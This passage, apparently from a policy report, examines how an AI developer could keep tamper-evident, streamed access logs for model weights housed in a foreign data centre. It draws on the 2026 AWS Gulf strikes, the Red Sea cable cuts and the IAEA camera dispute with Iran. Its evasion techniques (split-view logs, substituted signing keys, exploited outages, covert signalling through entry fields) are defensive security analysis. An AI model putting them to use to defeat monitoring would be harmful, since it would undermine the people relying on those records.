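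Ma and Tsudik considered having the machine write entries at a fixed rate, so a reader would know how many to expect. They rejected this as a poor use of the machine, because real events are unevenly spaced. The objection is fair for a busy server, but a badge system could add one line a minute with almost no extra load.

Their own solution is to keep a single tag for the whole log. Zhao and colleagues describe a simple version, in which ⊕ combines two strings of bits so that combining the same string twice cancels it out:

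*T<sub>i</sub>* = *T<sub>i−1</sub>* ⊕ MAC<sub>*K<sub>i</sub>*</sub>(*m<sub>i</sub>*)

The machine stores only the newest value and deletes the rest. After removing four entries, the intruder needs *T*<sub>496</sub> but finds only *T*<sub>500</sub>. To calculate *T*<sub>496</sub> from *T*<sub>500</sub>, they would need the individual tags of the four deleted entries, and the machine has already destroyed the keys that made them. A host that copied the first key could still calculate all of those tags.

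Ma and Tsudik found another weakness in Schneier and Kelsey's design, which affects a reader who checks a log before the trusted computer has received all of it. The reader sends the trusted computer only the last chain value and its tag. An intruder with the current key can alter earlier entries, recompute the chain and make a valid tag for the last one. The old tags no longer match, but nobody discovers this until the trusted computer checks every tag. A developer should therefore check all the tags even when the last one is valid.

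These designs have proved easy to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues show that a more recent system, KennyLoggings, allows truncation because it stores all its old tags in readable form next to the entries. An intruder can cut the log at, say, entry 496 and put back the tag from that point. In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, Hartung (2017) broke two signature schemes that Ma had published for this purpose in 2008 and found flaws in their security proofs. A developer should be wary of a host that has designed its own logging scheme.

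### Proving that one entry is in a billion

Checking a hash chain is slow. To confirm that one entry belongs to a log, the reader has to recompute every value between that entry and a checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach estimated in 2009 that this could take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events, while their own design needed 3 KB.

A cryptographic log can use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records. The server hashes each record, then hashes the results for records 1 and 2 together and does the same for 3 and 4. It then hashes those two values together to get the root, which depends on every record. The server signs the root as its checkpoint.

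Suppose the developer has this checkpoint and wants to confirm that record 3 is in the log. The host sends record 3, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash for records 1 and 2. The developer computes the root from these and compares it with the checkpoint.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof that an entry is in it needs only one more hash. For a log with 2<sup>30</sup> entries, about a billion, the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The host would have to find a collision in the hash function to produce a valid proof for an entry that isn't in the log.

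The host can also prove that it has only added to the log since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the developer has one root from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the host sends five hashes:

1. the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
2. the hash of entry 3
3. the hash of entry 4
4. the combined hash of entries 5 and 6
5. the hash of entry 7

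The developer recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match, entries 1 to 3 are unchanged. The developer can check this without seeing what the entries contain.

Crosby and Wallach assume that the company keeping the log may be dishonest from the start. This fits a host much better than the assumption behind forward-secure designs, which is that an intruder later takes over an honest machine. But they still trust whoever submits an event to report it correctly at the time. In a data centre the door controller submits the event, and the host owns the controller. Their design also needs frequent checks, because a host can safely tamper with anything it knows nobody will examine.

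Merkle trees could help with hosts' privacy objections, because a host can prove that an entry about one customer's rack is in the log without revealing other customers' visits. The host should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, because badge entries are so short that someone could guess one and confirm the guess by hashing it.

It is harder to prove that no other entry concerns rack 14. Crosby and Wallach suggest labelling each branch of the tree with a summary of the entries below it. The developer can then skip any branch labelled "nothing about rack 14", provided the host labelled the original entries honestly. The same labels let the host delete old entries under an agreed policy and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would be useful where privacy law limits how long it may keep records of staff movements.

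The largest system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same method to AI agents' actions. *VCT* (2026) describes how browsers, monitors and auditors can check that a certificate is in a log and that no earlier entry has been changed or removed.

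Certificate Transparency also benefits from the fact that a website's owner knows which certificates it requested and can search the logs for any it didn't. The developer could check a badge log in the same way for visits by its own engineers, but it has no independent knowledge of who else should have been in Hall 2 at 02:14.

### Showing different logs to different readers

A host can pass all these checks while keeping two logs, giving its insurer one that includes the 02:14 visit and the developer one that omits it. Each log only grows, and every proof within it is valid. *Fortress* (2026) calls this a split-view attack and describes two common defences: a public bulletin board where everyone sees the same checkpoint, and gossip, in which readers compare the checkpoints they received.

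A single comparison can be enough to reveal a split view. If the developer and the insurer both have a checkpoint for a log of 10,000 entries and the roots differ, the host has signed two incompatible histories. The two signatures are good evidence of this even for someone who trusts neither reader. But a split view is a risk only when a log has several readers. If the developer is the only reader, the host can give it a false log from the start.

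Gossip doesn't protect everyone equally. In a formal analysis, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) found a case where the ordinary client was protected but a misbehaving log could still defeat transparency for the monitor, which reads the log for suspicious entries.

Independent witnesses offer a more organised solution. A witness keeps the last checkpoint it saw and signs a new one only after the host proves that nothing earlier was changed or removed. The host therefore can't get an honest witness to sign two conflicting versions of the log. Readers refuse any checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

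The number of dishonest witnesses a host needs to support two histories depends heavily on how many signatures readers require. With *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, the host needs a group of *k* witnesses to sign each history. The two groups must share at least 2*k* − *n* members, and every shared member has to be dishonest. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. If readers require four signatures, the host needs at least three dishonest witnesses.

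The chip maker, the insurer and the other tenants are among the natural candidates to witness a data centre's log. They would see only hashes, so the host has little reason to object on privacy grounds. Ideally the witnesses would be in different countries, because a state that backed the host could pressure those within its borders. Even honest witnesses can confirm only that everyone sees the same log, which may still contain invented entries.

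### What do these logs cost, and what do they lose?

A badge system produces a few entries a minute, so almost any of these designs could handle it. Crosby and Wallach's prototype managed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing. A busy server can produce far more, and the logging software may then drop entries.

Zhao and colleagues measured this for their own system, Nitro, and several others. Nitro tags each entry inside the operating system's kernel, using a separate key for each processor core. They ran seven demanding workloads, including a simulated mail server, 30 times each on a 36-core virtual machine.

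| Logging system | Can it reveal tampering? | Log data lost across the seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| eAudit with cryptography added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2% |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, QuickLog2 also used between 16% and 895% extra processor time. Their own system, Nitro, did 10 to 25 times better under stress and 2 to 10 times better on ordinary work. An independent test would be welcome, but they have published the code and benchmarks.

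The losses are a serious problem for a relying party. If the server drops entries before tagging them, the remaining log can pass every check even if most of the night's entries are missing. If it drops them after tagging them, the checks fail and an accidental overload looks like tampering. A host could also overload a server on purpose while someone copied the weights.

A sudden loss of power is a separate risk. With the settings chosen for Nitro, entries wait in one area of memory for up to 200 milliseconds and then in another for up to a second. Someone who cut the power immediately after giving a command might therefore erase about the last 1.2 seconds of the log, which may be enough to hide the command.

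*CVM-Store* (2026) deals with crashes more directly. It provides storage for confidential virtual machines, including a type of log suited to audit records. The system sets a flag while it adds an entry, then clears the flag and increases a trusted counter when the entry is complete. If the flag is still set after a crash, the entry is unfinished. If the host restores an older copy of the disk to hide recent entries, that copy should no longer match the counter.

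*Pirateship* (2026) instead spreads the log over several machines with protected hardware. Logs of this type need 2*f* + 1 copies to survive *f* crashes, so three machines can keep working if one fails. Pirateship first protects new entries against crashes alone, which is fast, and then audits them in the background in case somebody has compromised the hardware. An attack can therefore affect only the newest entries, which are still waiting for an audit. But a host that runs all three machines can open each of them or switch them all off at once. The developer therefore gains far more from this design if it runs one copy in its own building.

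## What does streaming logs off-site add when the host controls the network?

Streaming gives the developer its own copy of each log entry within seconds of the event, and the host can't take that copy back. Under the 2025 guidelines, a host could have held the only copy of a badge log for eleven months. With a stream, an administrator who wants to remove an entry logged at 02:14 has to do so by about 02:15. Unlike a checkpoint, the streamed copy also preserves the original entry.

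Streaming also makes the host commit to its records early. Suppose the developer asks for last October's badge log because of a suspicious login on the 9th. If the log was kept only on-site, a dishonest host knows which night's entries to alter before handing it over. A host that streams its log would have to make any false entries on the 9th, before it knows what the developer will ask or what other evidence will turn up.

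The entries still travel over the host's network, so the host can slow or cut the connection. The developer then sees a gap in the log, but nearly all gaps have innocent causes.

### From the door to an outside receiver

Most servers and much network equipment can send log entries in a standard format called syslog. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Transport Mapping for Syslog* (Miao, Ma and Salowey, 2009) sets out how to send syslog over TLS, the encryption that also protects web pages. *Updates to the Cipher Suites in Secure Syslog* (Lonvick, Turner and Salowey) has since changed which ciphers this requires. TLS keeps people on the network from reading or altering the entries in transit, but it doesn't protect them after they arrive. A developer that later shows the log to an insurer can't use TLS to prove that it didn't write the entries itself.

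Kelsey, Callas and Clemm (2010), in *Signed Syslog Messages*, add signatures that stay with the log. A stream of badge entries built on their design could work like this:

1. The door controller reports `02:14:07, Hall 2 inner door, card 48213, granted` to a small computer, the signer.
2. The signer immediately sends the entry out over TLS and keeps a copy in a local buffer.
3. Within 30 seconds it sends a signature block. This is a special entry containing the hashes of up to 99 recent entries, the number of the first one, and a signature covering the whole block.
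4. Every minute it sends a heartbeat, even if no door has opened. The heartbeat contains the latest nonce from the developer's receiver and a list of the controllers and cameras that are still responding.
5. The receiver, in another country, notes the arrival time by its own clock, checks the signatures and looks for missing numbers.
6. If the connection fails, the signer goes on filling the buffer and sends the backlog when the connection returns.

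The heartbeats, the nonce and the long buffer are additions to the published design, but heartbeats can travel as ordinary syslog entries.

Suppose a signature block lists hashes for entries 4,001 to 4,020 and the developer has only 19 entries that match. The developer can tell the missing entry's number but not what it contained. The blocks are numbered too, so the developer can also detect a missing block once a later one arrives.

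An entry has no number until the signer produces its block. Kelsey and colleagues suggest a maximum wait of 30 seconds for logs that someone needs to check within about a minute, and five minutes where speed matters less. The developer should ask for the shorter wait, because an entry that disappears before it is numbered may leave no gap in the numbering.

Restarts are another weak point. Whenever the signer reboots, it starts numbering from 1 again and should increase a separate session number. Some devices can't store their last session number and always send 0. Kelsey and colleagues warn that frequent reboots can make it impossible to verify the order of the entries. The host controls the power and can force reboots, so the developer should require a signer that saves its session number and should treat every restart as a short gap in the log.

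### What can the host still do?

| What the host does | What the developer sees | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the stream | Entries and heartbeats arrive late | Nonces and the receiver's own clock |
| Cuts the stream | Silence | The buffer, or another connection |
| Throttles the stream | A growing backlog | Sending only small records live |
| Drops events before they reach the signer | Nothing unusual | A sensor the host doesn't own |
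| Feeds false events to the signer | Valid entries | Comparison with other records |
| Signs entries with the signer's key | Valid entries | A signer the host can't open |

The first three happen on the network. Because of TLS, the host's network staff can't pick out the 02:14 entry and hold back only that one. They would have to interfere with the whole stream, which is much easier to notice.

Delay alone doesn't let the host change anything, but it does delay the developer's reaction. If the host also set the signer's clock ten minutes fast, every entry in a stream running ten minutes late would look punctual. The receiver can detect this with nonces. If it sends a fresh number at 02:14 and the heartbeat containing that number doesn't come back until 02:24, the delay is obvious whatever the signer's clock shows.

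The host has a reasonable excuse for throttling the stream, because video uses a lot of bandwidth. If each of 200 cameras produced 2 megabits a second, streaming everything would take 400 megabits a second, or more than 4 terabytes a day, and a host could fairly refuse to pay for that. A badge log with heartbeats and signatures probably needs only a few megabytes a day. A sensible compromise is to stream the badge log and the cameras' signed lists of hashes and leave the video in the building, where the host could still lose footage but couldn't replace it undetected.

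The last three rows are more serious because they leave no gap. The signer accepts whatever the door controllers send it, so an event forged on a system like the old exos would reach California promptly and with a valid signature.

Kelsey and colleagues write, "Any party that controls a private key can sign anything it pleases." The developer should therefore supply the signer as a sealed device and record its key's fingerprint before shipping the device. Otherwise the host could substitute its own key at the start, and every later check would succeed.

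A host can also flood the receiver with entries. Kelsey and colleagues note that such flooding can push older entries out of the receiver's queue before their signatures arrive. The receiver can prevent this by storing everything and checking it later, since text takes little storage.

Streaming works very well against a lone administrator, who has no password for the developer's copy and can't turn off the stream without drawing attention to the minute it stopped. The host's management can do considerably more to get around it, especially if management chose the signer.

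### A full buffer and a disconnected door

Suppose the connection fails at 01:50 and returns at 05:10. The signer then sends 260 buffered entries, all consecutively numbered and validly signed. The developer can conclude that no numbered entry is missing.

The records can't prove that the sensors were working. If a technician unplugged the Hall 2 controller at 01:55, the signer received no events from that door to number. The buffered heartbeats include a list of controllers to catch this, and should show the controller as absent. But if the host replaced it with a device that gave the right responses, the list would show nothing missing and the log would show no activity at the door.

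The outage also gave a host with the signing key three hours and twenty minutes to alter an entry before sending it, instead of the usual seconds. No nonces reached the signer during the outage, so only the signer's own clock dates the entries from that period.

Even so, the buffer is worth having. If an administrator cuts the connection to hide a login, the entry still reaches California a few hours late. A year of badge entries fits on a cheap memory card, so a host can't easily claim that the buffer filled up. But it can claim that the device broke, or refuse to hand over the contents, as Iran did with recordings from nuclear inspectors' cameras.

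### How likely is it that somebody caused the gap?

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the stream from a building fails by accident 24 times a year, and the host deliberately cuts it once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. If the developer knows only that there is a gap, the probability that it was deliberate is:

0.2 / (0.2 + 24) ≈ 0.8%

In five years the developer would see 121 gaps, and 120 of them would have innocent causes. If it accused the host over every gap, the host would soon stop answering.

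Now suppose there is a second sign, such as a camera in aisle C failing in the same hour. Say this happens in 60% of deliberate gaps and 3% of accidental ones, so it is 20 times likelier under tampering. The probability becomes:

(0.2 × 20) / (0.2 × 20 + 24) ≈ 14%

That is enough to justify a visit but not an accusation, since six out of seven such gaps would still have innocent causes. If the developer investigated only the gaps with the second sign, it would also miss 40% of the deliberate ones.

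Another sign of the same strength would raise the probability of tampering to 77%, but only if the signs were independent. Often they aren't. For example, a power cut stops both the camera and the stream. If the camera also failed in 30% of accidental gaps, its failure would be only twice as likely under tampering, and the probability of tampering would be under 2%.

The developer can measure the figure of 24 by counting a host's outages for a few months. The figure of 0.2 is a guess, and there doesn't seem to be any good data for improving it. National internet outages give a rough idea of how common innocent causes are. HSToday's *Cloudflare Reports Fewer Global Government Internet Shutdowns, Ongoing Disruptions in Late 2025* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, tracked more than 180 disruptions worldwide in 2025. Only one in the last quarter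 was a government-directed shutdown, but for the next quarter Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) describes nationwide shutdowns in Uganda and Iran, and a near-complete one in the Republic of Congo around its presidential election. Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) notes that some outages never get a public explanation. These counts cover countries and large networks, so they miss local faults such as a loose cable in a single building.

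The shape of a gap doesn't reveal much about its cause either. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, compares two blackouts in Tanzania whose traffic data looked nearly identical. The government imposed one around an election in October 2025, and a power failure caused the other in June 2026.

A host may not have to cause a gap to take advantage of one. Ohlsen reports that Sudan shut down its internet ten times between 13 and 23 April 2026 to stop cheating in school exams, each time for about three and a half hours from 11:45 UTC. A host in such a country would know in advance when the developer's receiver would stop getting logs, and could schedule a visit to rack 14 for that afternoon. The arithmetic above concerns who caused a gap, so showing that the host didn't cause it would not rule out a visit.

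### Settling the response before the silence

Since the developer will rarely know why the stream stopped, its contract shouldn't make the response depend on the cause. It can instead set steps that follow automatically from the length of the silence and imply no accusation. The times here are illustrative:

| Length of silence | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | The receiver alerts both companies, and the host reports what it knows |
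| 15 minutes | The developer stops issuing decryption keys to servers in the building |
| 1 hour | The host preserves all video and logs, starting from an hour before the gap |
| 24 hours | The developer may send someone to inspect the rack |

Withholding keys affects only servers that need one, for example after a restart. A server that already has its key keeps running unless the developer's software has to renew its permission regularly and stops when it can't. Requiring renewal is safer, but if the 24 yearly outages last three hours each and the software stops after 15 minutes, the developer loses 66 hours of computing a year, a little under 1%. That seems reasonable for a model worth stealing, although the two companies will probably argue about who should bear the cost.

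If the contract excuses gaps in the log stream caused by storms or accidentally cut cables, which a host might argue is only fair, the cause of every gap will be open to dispute, and the host has most of the evidence. Waiting to settle each dispute would also give an intruder more time with the machines.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the UAE, "creating sparks and fire" (404 Media). AWS did not name drone strikes as the cause until the following afternoon, about a day and a half after the impact, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Iranian drones had hit two of its sites in the UAE directly, and another had landed near a site in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes caused structural damage, loss of power and water damage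 from putting out fires (Fortune, 2026).

A developer streaming logs from one of the AWS data centres hit by drones in the Middle East would have seen the heartbeats stop. It could easily have found a cause, because the strikes were in the news and Cloudflare measured more failed connections to both affected regions from outside. But even Amazon would have breached a contract that required a full explanation within an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reports that the operator was still waiting for permission to restore power safely, so the host couldn't have restarted the log stream by itself.

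At first, nobody could tell how long the gap would last. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a running notice from MongoDB, a database company that rents Amazon's machines, reported on 2 March that AWS expected recovery to take at least a day. By 1 April, MongoDB's customers in Bahrain could no longer change, move or back up what they had there. In September, MongoDB marked the incident as resolved to tidy its status page, but said the problem was continuing.

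The outage shows the value of an off-site copy more clearly than any case of tampering. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of its three UAE zones (a zone is one or more data centres meant to fail separately from the others). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) describes the loss as permanent. A badge log whose only copy was there would have been lost even under the strictest write-once lock, whereas a copy streamed to California would have preserved the entries up to the log's last second.

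A copy elsewhere in the same region might not have been enough. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the first strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, so recovery plans that relied on moving work between zones failed. Customers in Bahrain had more warning. AWS advised them to leave the region after the damage in March, and most did so before a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

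The receiver also has to be far away. Kong, whose software manages connections between other companies' programs, ran its Middle East service on the damaged infrastructure. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that it had to restore the endpoints that receive measurements from customers' software. A customer whose own servers were undamaged could therefore have had nowhere to send its records.

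None of this evidence shows what happened inside the buildings while they were offline. Firefighters and repair crews presumably entered, some doors may have had no power, and AWS's statements cover access to data, not where particular disks were. A developer with model weights in one of those halls would have had a good explanation for the gap in the logs but almost no record of who had been near the servers.

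War also makes later gaps harder to judge. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports that a second disruption followed drone activity in March, and that AWS didn't confirm whether the drone activity had damaged its buildings. In October, EnterpriseAM was still reporting intermittent strikes in the region. If fighting raised the number of innocent gaps in the earlier example from 24 a year to 100, the chance that any given gap was deliberate would fall to 0.2%. A host that wanted a gap could also blame it on the fighting.

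### The Red Sea cable cuts

The Red Sea cuts of September 2025 are a test case for a more ordinary excuse, a broken undersea cable. The monitoring group NetBlocks attributed the disruption to failures in two cable systems near Jeddah (Fortune, 2025). Kentik, a company that measures network traffic, had private information about breaks in two more (Kentik, 2025). The cause of the breaks was unconfirmed, though the leading theory was a ship's anchor.

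The connection mostly slowed rather than stopped. The two main UAE operators, Etisalat and du, each lost two of the international carriers that bring them traffic, and at least for Etisalat, the remaining carriers took on more traffic. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025) reports that Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic without interruption. Kentik called the effect on overall traffic in the affected countries subtle.

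So if a host in Abu Dhabi had blamed these cuts for a whole night without heartbeats, the developer would have had good reason to doubt it. A badge log needs very little capacity, and a heartbeat sent once a minute can easily tolerate an extra fraction of a second of delay. The excuse would be much more believable on a small island. According to Ohlsen, a single fibre cut near Saint Lucia in June 2026 took one of the island's largest providers almost completely offline for most of a day.

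The developer should be careful about small discrepancies, though. Microsoft's notice said the trouble started at 05:45 UTC on 6 September. Kentik saw most of the effects begin around 22:30 the previous evening, but a Google region in Qatar didn't slow down until about 11:00 on the 6th. A host that reported any of these times could have been telling the truth about its own connection.

### Would a second connection help?

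A second connection helps mainly by making accidental total outages rare. If each of two lines fails 24 times a year for three hours each time, independently of the other, both are down together only about 0.4 times a year. If the host deliberately cuts all connections once every five years, the probability that a total outage is deliberate rises from 0.8% with one line to about a third with two.

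Real lines share causes of failure. If two of the 24 outages are power cuts or fires that stop both lines, the probability drops to about 8%, which is still ten times better than with one line. The improvement depends on the lines being separate, and two cables from different companies may well share a trench.

A satellite link is the obvious way to avoid the trench. Kentik observed that part of the Yemeni operator YemenNet switched to a satellite service when the Red Sea cables failed. A modest satellite link could easily carry a stream of badge entries and hashes.

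However, the satellite dish has to go on the host's roof and take power from the host's supply. A developer in a colocation building can ask for its own battery and a sealed cable, but the host's staff can still reach the dish. The host's government also normally licenses satellite terminals, so it can refuse a licence or withdraw it later.

The host can also jam the signal, perhaps unintentionally. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who said the country's planned AI campus would include electronic jamming equipment to defend against drones and missiles. Depending on the frequencies, this equipment could interfere with a satellite link, or with the satellite time signal that some clocks rely on. The host would then have a credible explanation for a gap in the streamed logs that began during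 an air-raid alert.

Another line adds rather little against a state that backs the host. Iran kept most of its internet addresses visible to the world during its shutdown in early 2026 and appears to have blocked traffic by filtering, with exceptions for approved sites and users. Cloudflare measured traffic at well under 1% of its earlier level. A government with that control could stop one company's log stream and leave everything else running, or stop the stream on every land line at once.

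But a government that can filter selectively could also let one stream through a general blackout. A host country that wanted to attract foreign developers could promise in advance to do this for logs from named buildings. If the stream then stopped during an election shutdown, the shutdown would no longer explain why.

### Objections about secrecy and borders

A host can object that streaming a full badge log reveals too much, because the log shows when other tenants visit, how many guards work at night and when the hall is empty. Kelsey and colleagues allow a signer to sort entries into separately numbered groups, so each tenant could receive only its own entries and still notice a missing number. But the host decides which group an entry belongs to. If it files a visit to rack 14 under the neighbour's rack, the developer sees no gap in the numbers. An auditor trusted by both companies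 could receive the whole stream and look for misfiled entries.

The host may also worry about what else the developer's sealed device is sending. Kelsey and colleagues admit that their design does nothing to prevent hidden messages, and point out that someone could send Morse code by choosing odd or even priority numbers for the entries. A government could reasonably object to a foreign company's sealed device sending encrypted data out of a building that also houses government ministries' servers.

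The companies could agree to let the host read each entry after the signer has signed it and before it enters the encrypted connection. The host couldn't alter an entry without invalidating the signature, and blocking one would leave a gap in the sequence numbers. Fixed formats and a steady sending rate would leave less room for hidden messages. However, the developer would lose one advantage of TLS, because the host would know which entry to hold up.

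The legal objection is harder to design around. Many governments, banks and health providers must keep certain data inside their own country. Christian reports that, after the Gulf strikes, AWS customers under such rules couldn't lawfully move their data to a working region abroad and had to endure the outage. Badge logs record where employees were and when, so a host might face similar limits on sending them to California.

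The stream can omit some sensitive material. Log entries can include card numbers but not names, and the host can keep the cardholder list in the country and send only its hash abroad. If even card numbers can't leave, the host can send hashes alone, which leaves the developer with just checkpoints again. If the log itself was stored only in Bahrain, the developer would then have all its hashes, but nobody could recover the log.

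A receiver in the same country, run by a company unconnected to the host, may satisfy residency rules and would protect against a dishonest administrator. But it would still be within the same government's reach, and missiles that could hit the data centre might be able to hit it too. Christian thinks governments may eventually have to amend residency rules to allow foreign backups. A developer negotiating now could ask for a narrow exemption for access logs, and it has the best chance of getting one before its servers leave California.

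## What happened when inspected parties hosted the monitoring?

Nuclear inspectors, China's environment ministry and an American server maker have all relied on evidence from premises that somebody else controlled. Iran kept the inspectors' recordings, officials in Xi'an blocked the intake of an instrument that was working correctly, and the people charged in the server case allegedly filled a warehouse with replicas. None of the inspected parties is known to have broken any cryptography. For a developer, these cases are probably a better guide than the laboratory attacks to what a dishonest host would try, although none of them took place in a data centre.

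### How nuclear inspectors protect a camera

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't be in every plant all the time, so cameras watch long operations such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks. According to older IAEA figures, the agency had more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

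A seal does little to keep a container shut, but it shows whether somebody has opened it. Some seals are made of glass or ceramic, which breaks into fragments that are very hard to reassemble. Others pass a loop of optical fibre through the latch. Opening the latch breaks the loop, and the seal can then trigger a nearby camera.

The camera sits in a housing that would show signs of tampering. Electronics inside the housing sign each image close to the sensor, like the signed video described earlier, and a battery keeps the camera running for long periods without the plant's power. A developer could copy most of this design. With the battery, a host couldn't blame a power cut for missing footage, but it could still make the footage too dark to use by turning off the lights.

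Inspectors can guard against someone placing a picture in front of a camera's lens by putting two cameras in each other's view, so that anyone who approaches one appears on the other.

The cameras either send images to the IAEA as they record or store them for an inspector to review on site. IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, another older page, reports that about 420 of 1,250 cameras were remotely connected. The agency could see images from the other two-thirds only after the state let an inspector in.

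The agency also needs the state's consent to install the equipment. According to *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), it can apply its seals only if the detailed arrangements with the state provide for them, and it must work through governments. The European Commission, which runs its own nuclear inspections, can deal directly with the companies that operate the plants. A developer's position is closer to the Commission's, because its contract is with the host. That makes negotiation simpler, but the host's government hasn't promised the developer anything.

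### Equipment that neither side will trust

A state that hosts a monitoring camera may suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter, or that its pictures would help someone plan an attack. The inspectors may suspect that the state has altered it. Unless someone opens the camera, the state has to take the inspectors' word that it has no transmitter, but once the state opens it, the inspectors can no longer rely on it.

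Arms-control specialists partly solve this problem by supplying spares. Suppose the inspectors bring ten identical cameras and the state picks three at random to take apart and keep. The other seven are installed unopened. If the inspectors had hidden transmitters in two of the ten, the state would have a 53% chance of picking at least one of them, or 30% if they had bugged only one. An inspectorate that had to keep working in dozens of other countries would worry about those odds, but the state still couldn't rule out a single bugged camera.

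The same method would work for the sealed signing device that a developer might install to stream a host's logs. The device is cheap, so the developer could bring 20 and let the host dismantle ten. If one of the 20 were bad, the host would have a 50% chance of finding it, and the developer could still install a device that the host had never opened.

### The recordings that stayed in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal let the IAEA use seals, cameras and sensors in Iran and make daily visits. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) describes this as the most intrusive monitoring scheme anywhere. Iran complied until mid-2019, about a year after the United States left the deal, and then began to exceed the deal's limits.

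In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring required by the 2015 nuclear deal. Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, negotiated a temporary arrangement in Tehran under which the cameras would keep recording for up to three months, but Iran would keep the recordings. Iran promised to hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions and to erase them otherwise. The two sides extended the arrangement by a month, and it lapsed on 24 June 2021.

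The day before, an attack had damaged a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran blamed Israel. Of the agency's four cameras there, one was destroyed and another was badly damaged, and Iran took all four down. When it showed the remains to inspectors in September, the storage unit from the destroyed camera was missing. Grossi said publicly that he doubted Iran's explanation.

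Iran suggested that the saboteurs might have exploited the cameras, an idea Grossi called absurd. In December Iran agreed to let the agency install replacements, but it still kept the recordings. Under the same agreement, the agency provided a sample camera for Iranian security officials to examine while inspectors watched.

Elsewhere in Iran, the cameras' storage was filling up. A September 2021 agreement allowed inspectors to replace it, but the full storage units stayed in the country under both sides' seals, so neither side could open them without the other noticing. A developer and a host could store disputed video in the same way. This would protect the footage from undetected editing but wouldn't give the developer any right to watch it.

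In June 2022 the agency's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by having 27 cameras removed. About 40 others, which the agency operated under Iran's older, more basic safeguards agreement, remained.

### Withheld or forged?

Public evidence suggests that Iran withheld camera records but did not forge them. The IAEA does not appear to have accused it of faking an image. This would be expected if the seals and signatures worked, because refusing to hand over an image is easier than extracting a key from a sealed housing to forge one.

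But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The agency could test only the recordings that Iran released, so forgeries among the rest would have gone undetected. The missing storage unit at Karaj might have burned in the attack, or somebody might have removed it. Iran had another reason to withhold recordings, since it could trade them for sanctions relief.

Iran was less truthful in records that had no such protection. The agency concluded that Iran had failed to disclose sites connected with nuclear material, and a former American diplomat told CNN that it had presented information that was "laughably not true or plausible". So a party willing to give false explanations may still prefer to withhold a tamper-resistant record rather than falsify it. One country's behaviour doesn't establish a rule, but a developer with well-protected logs should probably expect refusals and delays more than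 forgeries.

Although the agency knew about this gap from the first day, by 2022 it had no continuous record of how many centrifuges Iran had made, and it later said it could not restore one. Cameras installed afterwards could count new centrifuges but couldn't show how many had left the workshops in the meantime.

An export-control agency could recover from such a gap by counting the chips, but a developer couldn't learn from a count whether somebody had copied its weights.

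### No access by late 2026

The situation has since become much worse. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and another war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September 2026, 23 members of the agency's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The vote came five and a half years after Iran began keeping the camera recordings. It followed from a broader finding of non-compliance in June 2025, so the cameras were only part of the dispute.

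A confidential IAEA report in November described a near-total loss of access. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other Iranian facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* adds that the agency's last estimate of Iran's most enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from June 2025. That month Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen and whose exact location the agency doesn't know.

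Iran blames the attacks for the loss of monitoring. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. He has a point about the bombed sites, which are hard to inspect under the threat of more strikes, but his argument doesn't account for the recordings that Iran kept from 2021 or the cameras removed in 2022.

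The inspectors' own side also contributed to the delay. A former agency official and a former US diplomat told CNN that the agency had sometimes played down problems for political reasons, partly to avoid confrontation with Iran. A developer could easily do the same. If its newest model runs in the host's building and would take months to move, senior managers may not want to hear about a gap that staff notice in the logs. This is another reason for the contract to specify what happens when a gap is found.

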